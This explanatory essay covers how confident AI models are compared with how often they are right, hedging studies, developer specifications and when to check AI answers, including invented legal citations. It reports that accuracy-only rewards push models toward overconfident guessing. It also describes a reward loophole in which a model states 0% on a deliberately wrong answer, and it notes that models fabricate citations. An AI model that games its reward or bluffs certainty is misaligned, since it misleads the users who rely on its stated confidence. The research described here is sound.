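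Later training can spoil the match between confidence and accuracy in several ways. Developers often train models on human ratings, and if raters prefer assured answers, the model will learn to sound assured. In the study of gardening, mathematics and medical answers described earlier, signs of high confidence slightly raised people's accuracy ratings. Those participants weren't training a model, so the result shows only that human ratings could plausibly create this pressure. But even a slight preference could have a large effect if training rewarded it repeatedly.

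Developers also reward models for right answers on problems with known solutions. The usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it encourages guessing and does nothing to make the model's stated confidence match its accuracy.

Some loss of calibration is desirable. When asked for a birthday it doesn't know, a base model would supply a date. An assistant that admits it doesn't know is a better adviser, but its answers no longer match its training text. Kalai and colleagues accept that such an assistant should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

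### Rewarding honest numbers

A developer can make the stated number count by subtracting its Brier loss from the reward. Suppose that an answer has a true probability p of being right and the model states q. The loss is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the expected loss is lowest when the model states the true probability. If p is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50%, and 0.30 for stating 100%.

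The loss must square the distance between the stated number and the result, or the model would learn to exaggerate. Without the square, a model that is right 70% of the time would have an average loss of 0.42 if it stated 70%, but only 0.30 if it stated 100%.

A reward for calibration alone has a loophole, because a model can give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% and have no loss at all. Damani and colleagues close it by keeping the point for a right answer:

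reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − Brier loss

If a model states its true probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model should choose the answer most likely to be right. A deliberate error stated with 0% confidence earns 0, which is less than any honest attempt with some chance of success. Not every scoring rule that rewards honesty has this property. The logarithmic score has no upper limit on its penalties, so an honest attempt at p = 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and a deliberate error would earn more.

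Damani and colleagues used their reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. These questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the team removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

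| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: calibration error | Six other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

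The model trained with the ordinary reward scored exactly as it would have if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer. On HotpotQA, its calibration error and Brier score were both 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers. Its calibration error there was lower than the base model's only because it was right more often. On the other datasets, where its accuracy hardly changed, its calibration got worse.

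Including the Brier loss in training nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while reducing accuracy only slightly, but it improved discrimination less. The trained model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, and it could have scored 0.235 by stating 62% confidence every time, so most of the gain came from learning how often it was right overall. With an AUROC of 0.69, the model still gave many wrong answers higher confidence than right ones.

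Training with the Brier loss also improved calibration much more than instructions did. When the researchers asked the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier loss had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

### New subjects

The model distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost as well on the other datasets (AUROC 0.68) as on HotpotQA, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. This may be because a model learns how often it is right on its training questions, and that rate is wrong for questions of a different difficulty. Another version, trained on mathematics, was also less well calibrated on other subjects, with an error of 0.25 compared with 0.10 on mathematics. The 0.25 was still about half the error of the version trained with the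 ordinary reward.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result. A related model trained with a Brier reward on trivia had a calibration error of 15.7 points on trivia and 33.3 on school mathematics. In this case discrimination also worsened, with the AUROC falling from 0.83 to 0.67. Researchers are still modifying the reward. For example, *RL-ARC* (October 2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. These experiments used small models, and it isn't clear how far leading developers have adopted such rewards.

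Models trained this way can also contradict themselves. If a model gives one answer at 70% confidence and, when asked again, a conflicting answer at 60%, at least one of the numbers is too high, because the answers can't both be right and the total is 130%. Damani and colleagues found that the total confidence across conflicting answers stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on new subjects. Anyone can add up a model's confidence in different answers to a question with a single right answer, and a total well above 100% is a sign of overconfidence even if the right answer is unknown.

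Because calibration transfers so poorly, the best guide to what a model's "90%" means in your work is your own record. The bookkeeper with sixty settled questions could ask the model how confident it is in each answer and note down the figure. Suppose 40 answers come with at least 90% confidence and one of them is wrong, while 5 of the 20 answers with lower confidence are wrong. The stated confidence is clearly of some use, since the error rates are 2.5% and 25%. But by the method in the last section, one error in 40 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%, so the bookkeeper would need more questions to establish that answers at 90% or above are right nine times in ten.

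## How a confident error differs from a hedged one

Suppose two sources each answer 100 questions and get 10 wrong. The first states every answer confidently. The second marks 20 of its answers as doubtful, and those 20 include 8 of its 10 errors. Checking an answer costs $1 and always reveals any error. Each uncaught error costs $8.

With the first source, the reader loses 100 by checking everything, or 10 × 8 = 80 by checking nothing. Checking a few answers at random doesn't help, because the reader loses 1 per check and avoids an average loss of only 0.8. The smallest loss is therefore 80. With the second source, the reader can check just the doubtful answers and lose 20. Two errors get through and add 16, for a total of 36. The two sources are equally accurate, but the second one's hedges reduce the loss by 44.

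Each of the eight hedged errors costs 1 instead of 8, which saves 56. The hedges on 12 correct answers lead to 12 unnecessary checks, which reduces the saving to 44.

If the second source's 20 hedges were instead placed at random, only two would fall on errors, on average. The reader would still spend 20 checking the hedged answers and would lose 64 to the other eight errors, or 84 in total. The reader would do better to ignore the hedges and lose 80, as with the first source.

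| Source | Check nothing | Check doubtful answers | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80 | – | 100 |
| 20 hedges, covering 8 errors | 80 | 36 | 100 |
| 20 hedges at random | 80 | 84 | 100 |

If k of the ten errors are among the 20 hedged answers, checking those answers saves 8k − 20. This is positive when k is at least 3, so even fairly crude hedges can be worth having.

The saving also depends on how much harm an uncaught error does. If the harm were only 2, even the doubtful answers wouldn't be worth checking. If it were 50, the reader should check every answer from either source, and the hedges would again save nothing.

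### How readers respond to expressed doubt

The saving of 44 requires readers to check the doubtful answers and accept the others. Experiments suggest that people notice hedges but don't always respond this way.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people judged answers from three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o). Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. When the models explained their answers in their usual style, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, distinguished them much better, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78.

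In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates rose with each step up in stated confidence, whichever model wrote the answer. The researchers also varied the length. The long explanations typically ran 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest replies had about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People gave higher estimates after longer explanations but were no better at spotting errors (AUROC 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest replies). A long explanation after a hedge may therefore offset some of the hedge's effect.

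The wording in that experiment was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To see what matching the two might achieve, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which wording and confidence happened to agree. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But hedges are much less useful to someone who can't look anything up. When participants also had to choose an answer themselves, the matching didn't make their choices more accurate. Most of them lacked specialized knowledge, and when they rejected the model's answer they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model.

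In *I'm Not Sure, But*, an earlier study by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Some had no AI help. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web. For one group, half of the answers began with a personal hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong, because the researchers placed them at random.

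Participants who saw the personal hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw the same answers without hedges. The impersonal hedges produced a smaller gain, to 67.9%, which wasn't statistically significant. People with no AI did best, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

It may seem odd that random hedges helped at all. They worked by making people more cautious. In the group with personal hedges, participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Extra caution is useful when half of the answers are wrong, but it also led some people to reject correct ones. An exploratory analysis compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group:

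| Wording | Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Personal: no hedge → hedge | 92.2% → 89.2% | 43.6% → 52.0% |
| Impersonal: no hedge → hedge | 94.8% → 83.1% | 32.8% → 48.0% |

If people reacted the same way to a system that was wrong only 10% of the time, random hedges would do more harm than good. The personal hedge would lose 3 points on 90% of the questions and gain 8.4 points on the other 10%, a net loss of about 2 points. The impersonal hedge would have a net loss of about 9. By these figures, the personal hedge helps only where more than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. It would help on the second source's 20 doubtful answers, 40% of which are wrong, but not on its answers as a whole. These estimates are rough, and people might well learn to respond differently to a more accurate system.

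Showing doubt in more detail isn't necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with GPT-4o-mini's answers, four of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading behind individual words, with darker red for greater uncertainty.

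None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Those who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw no display. Those who saw a score for each step clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without a display, and did fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants judged the answer from the display instead of looking elsewhere. Relying on the display would be reasonable if the scores were reliable, but the researchers deliberately kept the model's own estimates, which are often overconfident. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond to a display that reliably marked the errors.

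### Confident and hesitant advisers

Psychologists have studied the same problem with human advisers. People tend to believe confident speakers, which some researchers call the confidence heuristic. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people do this because, without other information, they assume confidence is a sign that the speaker is right. Once people learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts, they judge the speaker by that instead.

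In an experiment described in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than a hesitant one. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about their own activities earlier that day, participants found the hesitant witness more credible. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) concludes that an error does more damage to a witness who was sure of it.

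Someone who wrongly says "It was definitely noon" shows that their "definitely" is unreliable, which casts doubt on everything else they said with the same certainty. If they had said "I think it was about noon," they would still have been wrong, but they would have given fair warning.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found a similar pattern with 184 people who guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant got advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture and whose stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. For the first five photographs, the advice was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. They later rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5.

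| Adviser's record | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence raised the ratings of advisers who were right and lowered the ratings of those who were wrong. But the researchers found no significant effect of confidence on how far people moved their own guesses toward the advice. Even people whose adviser had been wrong five times moved about halfway, on average.

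People seem to lose only slightly more trust in a chatbot after a confident error than after a hedged one. In *When Should I Trust This?*, the study of gardening, mathematics and medical answers described earlier, participants rated their trust in the chatbot on a five-point scale before and after learning whether its answer was right. Learning that it was wrong lowered trust by about 1.4 points. Across right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points if the chatbot had shown high confidence and 0.41 if it had shown low confidence. Part of that difference could be because people trusted the high-confidence answers more to begin with.

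### When nobody notices the error

All of these penalties apply only if someone discovers the mistake. In a second experiment with 377 people, Sah and colleagues gave one group free feedback on the adviser's accuracy and another group none. Without feedback, participants rated confident advisers as more credible than hesitant ones (3.54 compared with 3.20), whether the advice was right or wrong. They also moved 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's estimate, but 60% toward a hesitant one's.

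A third group could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph. At least once, 53% of participants with a hesitant adviser did so, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser, although confident advisers were wrong just as often. Among participants who never bought feedback, confident advisers had about twice as much influence as hesitant ones.

Confidence can therefore protect the reputation of an adviser who is often wrong. People who feel sure of the adviser have less reason to check, and if they don't check, they can't discover the errors.

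A sensible reader of the two sources at the start of this section checks 20 of the second source's answers and finds eight errors, but checks none of the first source's answers and so finds no errors there. The first source then looks perfect and the second looks unreliable, even though each made ten errors. The uncaught errors may eventually do visible damage, but by then the reader may not remember where the information came from. Someone who misses out on a benefit because a chatbot wrongly told them that they didn't qualify may never find out.

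In cross-examination, a lawyer looks for a witness's mistakes. A chatbot's user usually has no such help, so people's tendency to penalize confident errors protects users much less than the witness experiments might suggest.

### The case against hedging

The weakest hedge is a notice, placed under every answer, that AI can make mistakes. In the two-source example, it would produce 100 flags for 10 errors. The reader would still have to choose between checking everything, for 100, and checking nothing, for 80.

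*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested warnings about the risks of using language models for health information. The warnings lowered people's trust in the models but had no significant effect on how confident people felt about deciding when to rely on them. That confidence averaged 3.85 on a five-point scale with a warning and 3.97 without one.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not affect whether medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in another study it helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. For example, a notice that a chatbot often confuses English and Scottish rules would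 give a reader in Glasgow a reason to check answers about those rules more than others.

General warnings are easy to add, and companies may hope they reduce legal liability. Blanchard and colleagues think this protection is limited, citing a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

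A hedge on a particular answer can still fail if readers interpret it differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the report, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. He recalled in a 1964 essay that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. "Likely" leaves similar room for disagreement. With the costs used above, a check is worthwhile if the chance of an error is more than one in eight, so someone who takes "likely" to mean 90% will accept the answer, while someone who takes it to mean 70% will check it.

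Numbers are more precise, but people also disagree about what they measure. *When Should I Trust This?* reports interviews with eight chatbot users about confidence labels. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between interpretations during the interview. A short explanation next to the number, such as "about 85 in 100 answers with this score are right", would help, provided it was true.

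Hedging too many answers can be nearly as useless as hedging none. Suppose a source hedges 60 of its 100 answers, and all ten errors are among them. Checking the 60 catches every error, but the saving is only 20, compared with 44 for the source that hedged 20 answers and missed two errors. If 80 answers were hedged instead of 60, the saving would be zero.

Readers lose more if they discard doubtful answers instead of checking them. Of the second source's 20 doubtful answers, 12 are right. If a right answer is worth 5 to the reader, a reader who discards all 20 loses 60, plus 16 from the two unmarked errors. That total of 76 is only slightly less than the 80 the reader would lose by accepting everything. A patient who ignores correct advice to see a doctor because it began with "I'm not sure" could lose far more.

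Frequent hedging also makes a product less appealing. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, personal hedges made participants more accurate but less willing to use the search engine again. One complained that it was "very non-committal". The complaint was fair, because the search engine hedged half of its answers, whether or not they were correct.

### What developers ask of their models

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how the company's models should behave, came out in May 2024 and ranked five outcomes. From best to worst, they were a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

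The two-source example supports ranking confident errors below hedged ones, because a confident error harms the reader much more. But the ranking is hard to apply, since a model has to choose its wording without knowing whether it is right. If the second source had declined to answer its 20 doubtful questions, the reader would have avoided eight hedged errors, which are easy to catch, but lost 12 correct answers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, which a ranking doesn't specify.

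A February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a more practical rule of thumb, which was that the model should mention its uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does, taking into account how much harm a mistake could cause. OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026, so earlier versions show the company's approach but not necessarily its current wording.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence. It also counts needless caveats as a sign of excessive caution, so it discourages defensive hedging as well as bluffing.

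These approaches usually lead to the same answer, but Anthropic's standard concerns whether Claude's words match its confidence, while OpenAI's 2025 rule puts more weight on what the user will do with the answer. Suppose someone idly asks who directed a forgotten film, and the model is 70% sure. Under OpenAI's rule, it could arguably leave out the doubt because nothing depends on the answer, whereas Anthropic's standard would favor a brief "I think". If the person were about to print the name in a book, both would call for a hedge.

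Models have not always behaved this way. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which models tended to sound helpful and decisive instead of expressing doubt, and used hedging words inconsistently. One of those studies found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious. OpenAI's rule of thumb would recommend the opposite, because people in serious situations have the most to lose from a confident error.

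## Deciding which claims to check

Suppose that summarizing a long contract takes you 120 minutes. A model can do it almost at once, but you need 20 minutes to check the result, and one time in five it is bad enough that you have to do the whole job yourself. On average you will spend

20 + 0.2 × 120 = 44 minutes

A source that fails one time in five therefore still saves you 76 minutes per contract.

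### When the saving disappears

This calculation assumes that asking the model takes no time, that a failed summary is worthless and that your own summaries are always right. Above all, it assumes that the 20-minute check catches every error and never rejects a good summary.

If the check really is that good, the model can be very unreliable and still be worth using. You break even only when it fails 83% of the time, because 20 + 0.83 × 120 is about 120. The time spent checking is often a bigger problem. If the model fails one time in five, you save nothing when the check takes 96 minutes, and it might well take that long if you have to read the contract to find out what a summary left out.

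Missed errors are harder to notice because they make the work look faster. If the check catches only 80% of the errors, you redo 16% of the summaries instead of 20%, and your average time falls to 39 minutes. But 4% of your finished summaries are wrong. You save about 81 minutes per contract, which is about 2,000 minutes (34 hours) for each missed error (81 ÷ 0.04). If a missed error costs you more than that time is worth, the advantage disappears. A mistake about a termination clause could easily cost that much.

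Whether delegating adds errors also depends on how many you make yourself. If you get 5% of contracts wrong working alone, delegating with this imperfect check leaves you with about as many errors as before.

### A rule for a single claim

Most answers contain many claims, and only some are worth checking. For any one of them, let p be the probability that it is wrong, d the detection rate of the check and c the cost of the check. Let H be the harm that an uncaught error would do, and R the cost of putting a caught one right. The expected costs are

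no check: p × H

check: c + p × (1 − d) × H + p × d × R

Checking therefore saves p × d × (H − R) and costs c. If L stands for H − R, the loss you avoid by catching the error, you should check when

p × d × L > c

For the contract summary, p is 0.2, d is 0.8, c is 20 minutes and R is 120 minutes. The check is worthwhile if L is more than 125 minutes, meaning an uncaught error would lose you more than 245 minutes. If it would lose you less, it is better to use the model's summary unchecked.

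A check is worthless if you would do the same thing whatever it showed, because L is then zero. Chu and Huang (2026) found in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* that AI models often buy such checks. They gave seven models simulated projects with unreliable partners and told them the exact costs and probabilities. In one project, testing a source cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046 on average, but six of the seven models paid for the test. In the 32 projects where skipping an early test was best, the models bought 108 tests in total, 61 of which could not have reduced later costs.

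A second check is usually worth less than the first. In the contract example, about 5% of the summaries that pass the first check are wrong, so p falls from 20% to 5%. A second check with the same cost and detection rate would be worth doing only if L were about four times as large as the first check required.

The rule also leaves out false alarms. If a check sometimes rejects correct claims, the cost of acting on those rejections belongs in c.

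### Opening hours, a dose and a citation

The numbers in these examples are invented. The best source for p is your own record with similar questions. The value of d depends on the kind of check, which the next section covers.

| Claim | p | d | L | p × d × L | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop hours, 40-minute trip | 5% | 0.90 | 40 min | 1.8 min | 1 min |
| Shop hours, 5-minute trip | 5% | 0.90 | 5 min | 0.2 min | 1 min |
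| Child's dose of a painkiller | 1% | 0.95 | $1,000 | $9.50 | $2 |
| Legal citation: does the case exist? | 1% | 0.99 | $5,000 | $49.50 | $10 |
| Legal citation: does it support the point? | 10% | 0.80 | $2,500 | $200 | $150 |

Looking up a shop's hours on its website takes a minute. That is worth doing before a 40-minute round trip but not before a five-minute one. On a public holiday, the chance that the hours the model gave are wrong might rise to 30%, and then even the short trip would justify the minute.

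A parent can check the painkiller dose by reading the leaflet or calling a pharmacist, which takes five minutes (about $2 of their time). Most wrong doses do little harm, but suppose one in twenty leads to $20,000 of hospital treatment, an average of $1,000 per wrong dose. Even though the model is right 99% of the time, the check is then worth nearly five times its cost.

The case for checking is much stronger when an error can kill. If one wrong dose in a thousand were fatal, and we valued a life at $10 million, L would rise to $11,000. Checking would then be worthwhile unless the model was wrong less than about once in 5,000 answers. To show that the error rate was that low, you would need 15,000 answers in a row without an error, by the rule of three from the section on error rates. No parent will have such a record, so parents should check the dose however accurate the model has been.

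The legal citation needs two checks because the case might not exist or might be misdescribed. At $300 an hour, the two minutes a lawyer needs to find out whether the case exists cost $10. Suppose that a discovered fake costs the lawyer $10,000 in fines, extra work and lost business, and that the court or the other side would notice it half the time. L is then $5,000. A misdescribed case is less likely to be noticed, so L is only $2,500. Reading the case takes half an hour, which costs $150, so it is still worth doing, but only narrowly.

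If you don't have time for every check that passes the test, the ones to do first are those with the highest p × d × L per dollar or minute spent. For the lawyer, this means looking up all the citations before reading any of the cases.

### Losses that are easy to undercount

Many errors are easy to fix once you notice them. If a model gives you the wrong number for a restaurant, you find out when a stranger answers. The loss is much larger when an error leads you to do something you can't reverse, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Checking is useless after such a step, so the time to check is just before it.

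Expected loss is a poor guide when a loss would ruin you. Suppose you are about to send a $50,000 house deposit to an account number that has a 0.01% chance of being wrong. The expected loss is $5, so by that measure a $10 phone call to check the number isn't worth making. Most people should make the call anyway, because losing their savings would hurt them far more than 5,000 times as much as losing $10. People buy insurance for the same reason, although it costs more on average than it pays out.

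A person deciding whether to check a claim may also count only their own share of the loss. Suppose a consultant could spend $50 to check a figure that has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the check would catch an error 90% of the time. An error would cost the consultant $200 and the client $20,000. The check would prevent an average loss of $3.60 for the consultant but about $364 for the two of them together, so the client has good reason to ask for it in the contract.

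Such losses happen in court. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of legal decisions about content that AI made up. In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on legal authorities that did not exist. Neither party had written the award, but they had presumably paid for the arbitration and waited for the result.

An error also does more damage if other work depends on it. Suppose a growth rate in a spreadsheet has a 5% chance of being wrong, a ten-minute check would catch 90% of errors, and each calculation that uses the rate would take ten minutes to redo. On average, the check saves more time than it takes once 23 calculations depend on the rate. It should come before those calculations, because if you caught the error afterwards you would still have to redo them.

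Errors can accumulate when each round of work builds on the last. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyze AI systems that generate ideas, keep those that pass a check and then train on what they kept. Suppose a system produces 500 false ideas in every round and the check lets through 2% of them, or ten. If the same round also adds 100 new true ideas, about 9% of what the system adds is false. Once the easy discoveries are gone and a round adds only five true ideas, the false share rises to two-thirds, even though the check is no worse. The same could happen to a person who keeps a file of notes from a model and builds on it for months.

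### Why a better AI can make someone's work worse

At work, checking usually takes the checker's own effort, while a mistake mostly harms the employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, worked out what a rational worker would do in that position. In their theory, the quality of some people's work falls when the AI improves, even though nobody is lazy or gullible.

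A worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to the AI, and after delegating can put some effort s, from 0 to 1, into checking. If the check exposes an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. If the AI is right with probability a and the worker with probability w, then

success rate when delegating = a + (1 − a) × D(s) × w

D(s) is the detection function, the probability that effort s exposes an error. It is zero without effort and rises more and more slowly, because people find the obvious errors first. In the main example it is

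D(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2ks)

where k is the worker's skill at checking, from 0 to 1. At full effort, someone with a skill of 1 catches 67% of the errors, while someone with a skill of 0.1 catches 17%.

The worker gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Full checking effort costs 1 point, and so does doing the task by hand if the worker is fast. (A slow worker might pay 4.) The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI 65%. A fast worker who is bad at checking, with a skill of 0.1, compares

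by hand: 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5

delegating without checks: 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1

and does the task by hand. If the employer then buys a better AI that is right 70% of the time, delegating without checks is worth 3.8. The worker switches, and the success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

Checking wouldn't help this worker, by the same rule as before. The probability of an error is now 0.30, full effort catches 17% of errors, and catching one gains 9.5 points after deducting the points for redoing the task. The expected gain from full effort is 0.30 × 0.17 × 9.5, or about 0.5 points, which is less than the 1 point deducted for that effort. Less effort isn't worthwhile either.

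A fast worker who is good at checking, with a skill of 1, does much better with the same two AIs:

| Worker | AI right 65% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Bad at checking | by hand, 75% success | delegates without checks, 70% success |
| Good at checking | delegates with checks, 81% success | delegates with checks, 83% success |

The employer in this example gains 14 points from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears 30% of the worker's costs. The value of the first worker's output to the employer therefore falls from 7.2 to 6.2, below Huang and colleagues' minimum standard of 6.4. The worker gains 0.3 points by switching.

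The switch is abrupt because the benefit of delegating is proportional to the share of tasks delegated. If delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating all of them. A small difference in checking skill can also cause an abrupt switch. With the 65% AI, a fast worker whose checking skill is just below 0.35 does everything by hand. A fast worker just above 0.35 delegates everything, checks with about three quarters of full effort, and succeeds about 74% of the time, slightly less often than the one working by hand. But among workers who already delegate, checking effort rises gradually from zero as their skill improves.

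Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the switches easy to see, so they don't show how common the effect is. In a variant where delegating a larger share of the work becomes increasingly costly, the switch is smoother, but quality can still fall. In the basic theory, workers know how reliable the AI is. If they overrate it, more of them delegate when they shouldn't.

The paper also fits the theory to data on one clinician who read 38 sets of chest X-rays. A reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded on 44.7% alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone succeeded on 36.8%. The AI's help cut the time by about a third. By the formula above, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The percentages correspond to 17, 15 and 14 readings out of 38, so this apparent case of the problem could be due to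 chance. The paper presents it only to illustrate how to apply the theory.

Employers could train people to check, which in the paper's examples was usually the cheapest way to bring a worker up to standard. They could also reward checking directly. A reward of 0.2 points for full effort makes more workers check, but the fast worker who is bad at checking would need more than 0.4 to make any checking worthwhile.

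### When checking becomes the bottleneck

In the contract example, you spend 20 of the 44 minutes checking and the other 24 redoing failed summaries. If a better model fails only one time in twenty, the total falls to 26 minutes, more than three quarters of it checking. Even with a model that never failed, you would spend 20 minutes per contract if you kept checking, so the model can make you at most six times as fast.

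Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply this idea to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the cost of automating a task is falling exponentially as computing gets cheaper, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying the result can fall, so the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check should widen. They think chat, images and short pieces of code were the first uses to catch on because people can judge the results in seconds.

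Catalini and colleagues are most worried about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Competition pushes companies to use such work unchecked, because they keep the savings while much of the harm may fall on others. Catalini and colleagues also expect a shortage of people who can check the work, because experts learned their judgment partly by doing routine tasks as juniors, and companies are automating those tasks.

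Both papers conclude that skipping checks can be rational for the person or company that does it. Huang and colleagues assume a fixed price for checking and ask who will pay it, while Catalini and colleagues argue that checking will become the scarce resource.

The argument for a bottleneck is strongest for work that only people can judge, such as whether a summary includes everything that matters to a particular client. For other work, software can do much of the checking, as it did for the Riemann proof. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence because both may miss the same errors. This is a good objection to asking a second chatbot, but it applies much less to a proof checker or a search of a court's records.

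Better models should also reduce the need for checking. If p falls to a tenth of its old value, a check is worthwhile only when L is ten times as large, so people could reasonably stop checking many claims. But the total amount of checking may not fall if people then delegate longer tasks. A model that can do a week's work unsupervised may make fewer errors per page, but its work takes longer to check, and a mistake on the first day can spoil the work that follows.

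### Invented citations in court

A lawyer with access to a legal database can find out in a couple of minutes whether a case exists. Even so, Charlotin's count of decisions about AI-invented material rose from about 712 at the end of 2025 (*AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Bloomberg Government, 2025) to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert, 2026).

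New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of this year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools. He doesn't consider invented citations a major problem, and told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered". We can't tell from this count how common the problem is, because it includes only filings that led to a decision, and nobody knows how many other filings used AI.

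Many of the people involved were not lawyers. When Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analyzed the database in October 2026, it found that 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Checking is harder for someone without legal training, who may not know where to look up a case or how to read it.

Most of the 587 lawyers' entries record no financial penalty. Vaquill found dollar amounts above $1 in 158 of them, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. These sums include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. Vaquill also found professional sanctions in 116 entries. If a penalty is $3,000, a $10 lookup that catches nearly every fake saves money on average when more than about one citation in 300 is invented and would lead to a penalty.

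Courts sometimes go much further. In March 2026, a federal appeals court ordered two Tennessee lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus their opponents' legal fees and double costs, for more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not find that AI was the source. Lawyers also can't count on their opponents to find the errors. In the Mississippi fee dispute *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides filed briefs with invented citations. The judge removed all four lawyers from the case and barred two of them from the district for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

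The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *LNU v. Blanche* (3 June 2026) describes in detail how citations in a legal brief went unchecked. A California immigration firm had unlicensed law graduates write its briefs. One brief cited two cases that did not exist, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The firm had banned AI and told the writers to check their citations, but the lawyer who signed the brief did not read the cases. The government's lawyers did not point out the fakes. A second lawyer at the firm noticed them while preparing for the hearing.

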